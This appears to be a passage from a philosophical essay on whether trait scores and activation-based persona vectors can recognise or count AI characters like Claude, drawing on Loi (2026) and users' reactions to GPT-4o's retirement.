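On this account, a persona that a model could play but isn't playing is only potential. A region on the map of activations would represent a disposition to produce a certain kind of character, and a character would exist only once a conversation brought it out. Trait scores could describe that disposition well without showing how many characters exist. The account seems right that personas depend on users as well as models, but it doesn't explain as easily why the same Assistant appears in millions of unrelated conversations. The obvious explanation for that is the model's training.

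#### Recognising a character without identifying an individual

Loi (2026), in *This Is So Claude!*, separates two questions that trait-based boundaries tend to treat as one. Regular users sometimes feel that an unfamiliar text sounds just like Claude. They may be right even if a person wrote it as a parody, just as a listener can recognise David Gilmour's style in another guitarist's solo. The same character can appear in different models or conversations, and one conversation can continue after its character has changed.

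If so, the case of two conversations with one profile is an objection to using traits to count individuals, but not to using them to recognise personas. This is a good defence of using traits for the more modest purpose of recognition, but it depends on there being a character to recognise, which Loi doesn't claim to have shown.

When people say a text sounds like Claude, they may only be reacting to the brand or to a few familiar phrases. Loi proposes a test in which raters judge how much unfamiliar texts sound like Claude, without knowing the source and with those phrases removed. If the ratings agree across many kinds of task and predict how the model will respond to new ones, the best explanation may be a real pattern of dispositions. Researchers could then look for an activation profile that predicts the ratings, and check whether steering along it changes what the model focuses on as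 well as its phrasing.

Such a profile would apply only within one model, because activation spaces differ between models. For example, researchers can't directly use a persona vector from Qwen to score Llama. To find out whether two models share a persona, they need scores based on behaviour, and they have to choose which behaviours to include.

Whether traits are enough to identify a persona depends on what someone wants to know. When OpenAI tried to retire GPT-4o, many users complained that they had lost a warm and familiar model, and Loi suggests that they may have missed its character. Another model with the same trait profile might have satisfied them. But a user who wants to know whether the chatbot that made a promise yesterday is the one replying today needs the record of the conversation, because a chatbot in a separate conversation could have exactly the same trait scores.
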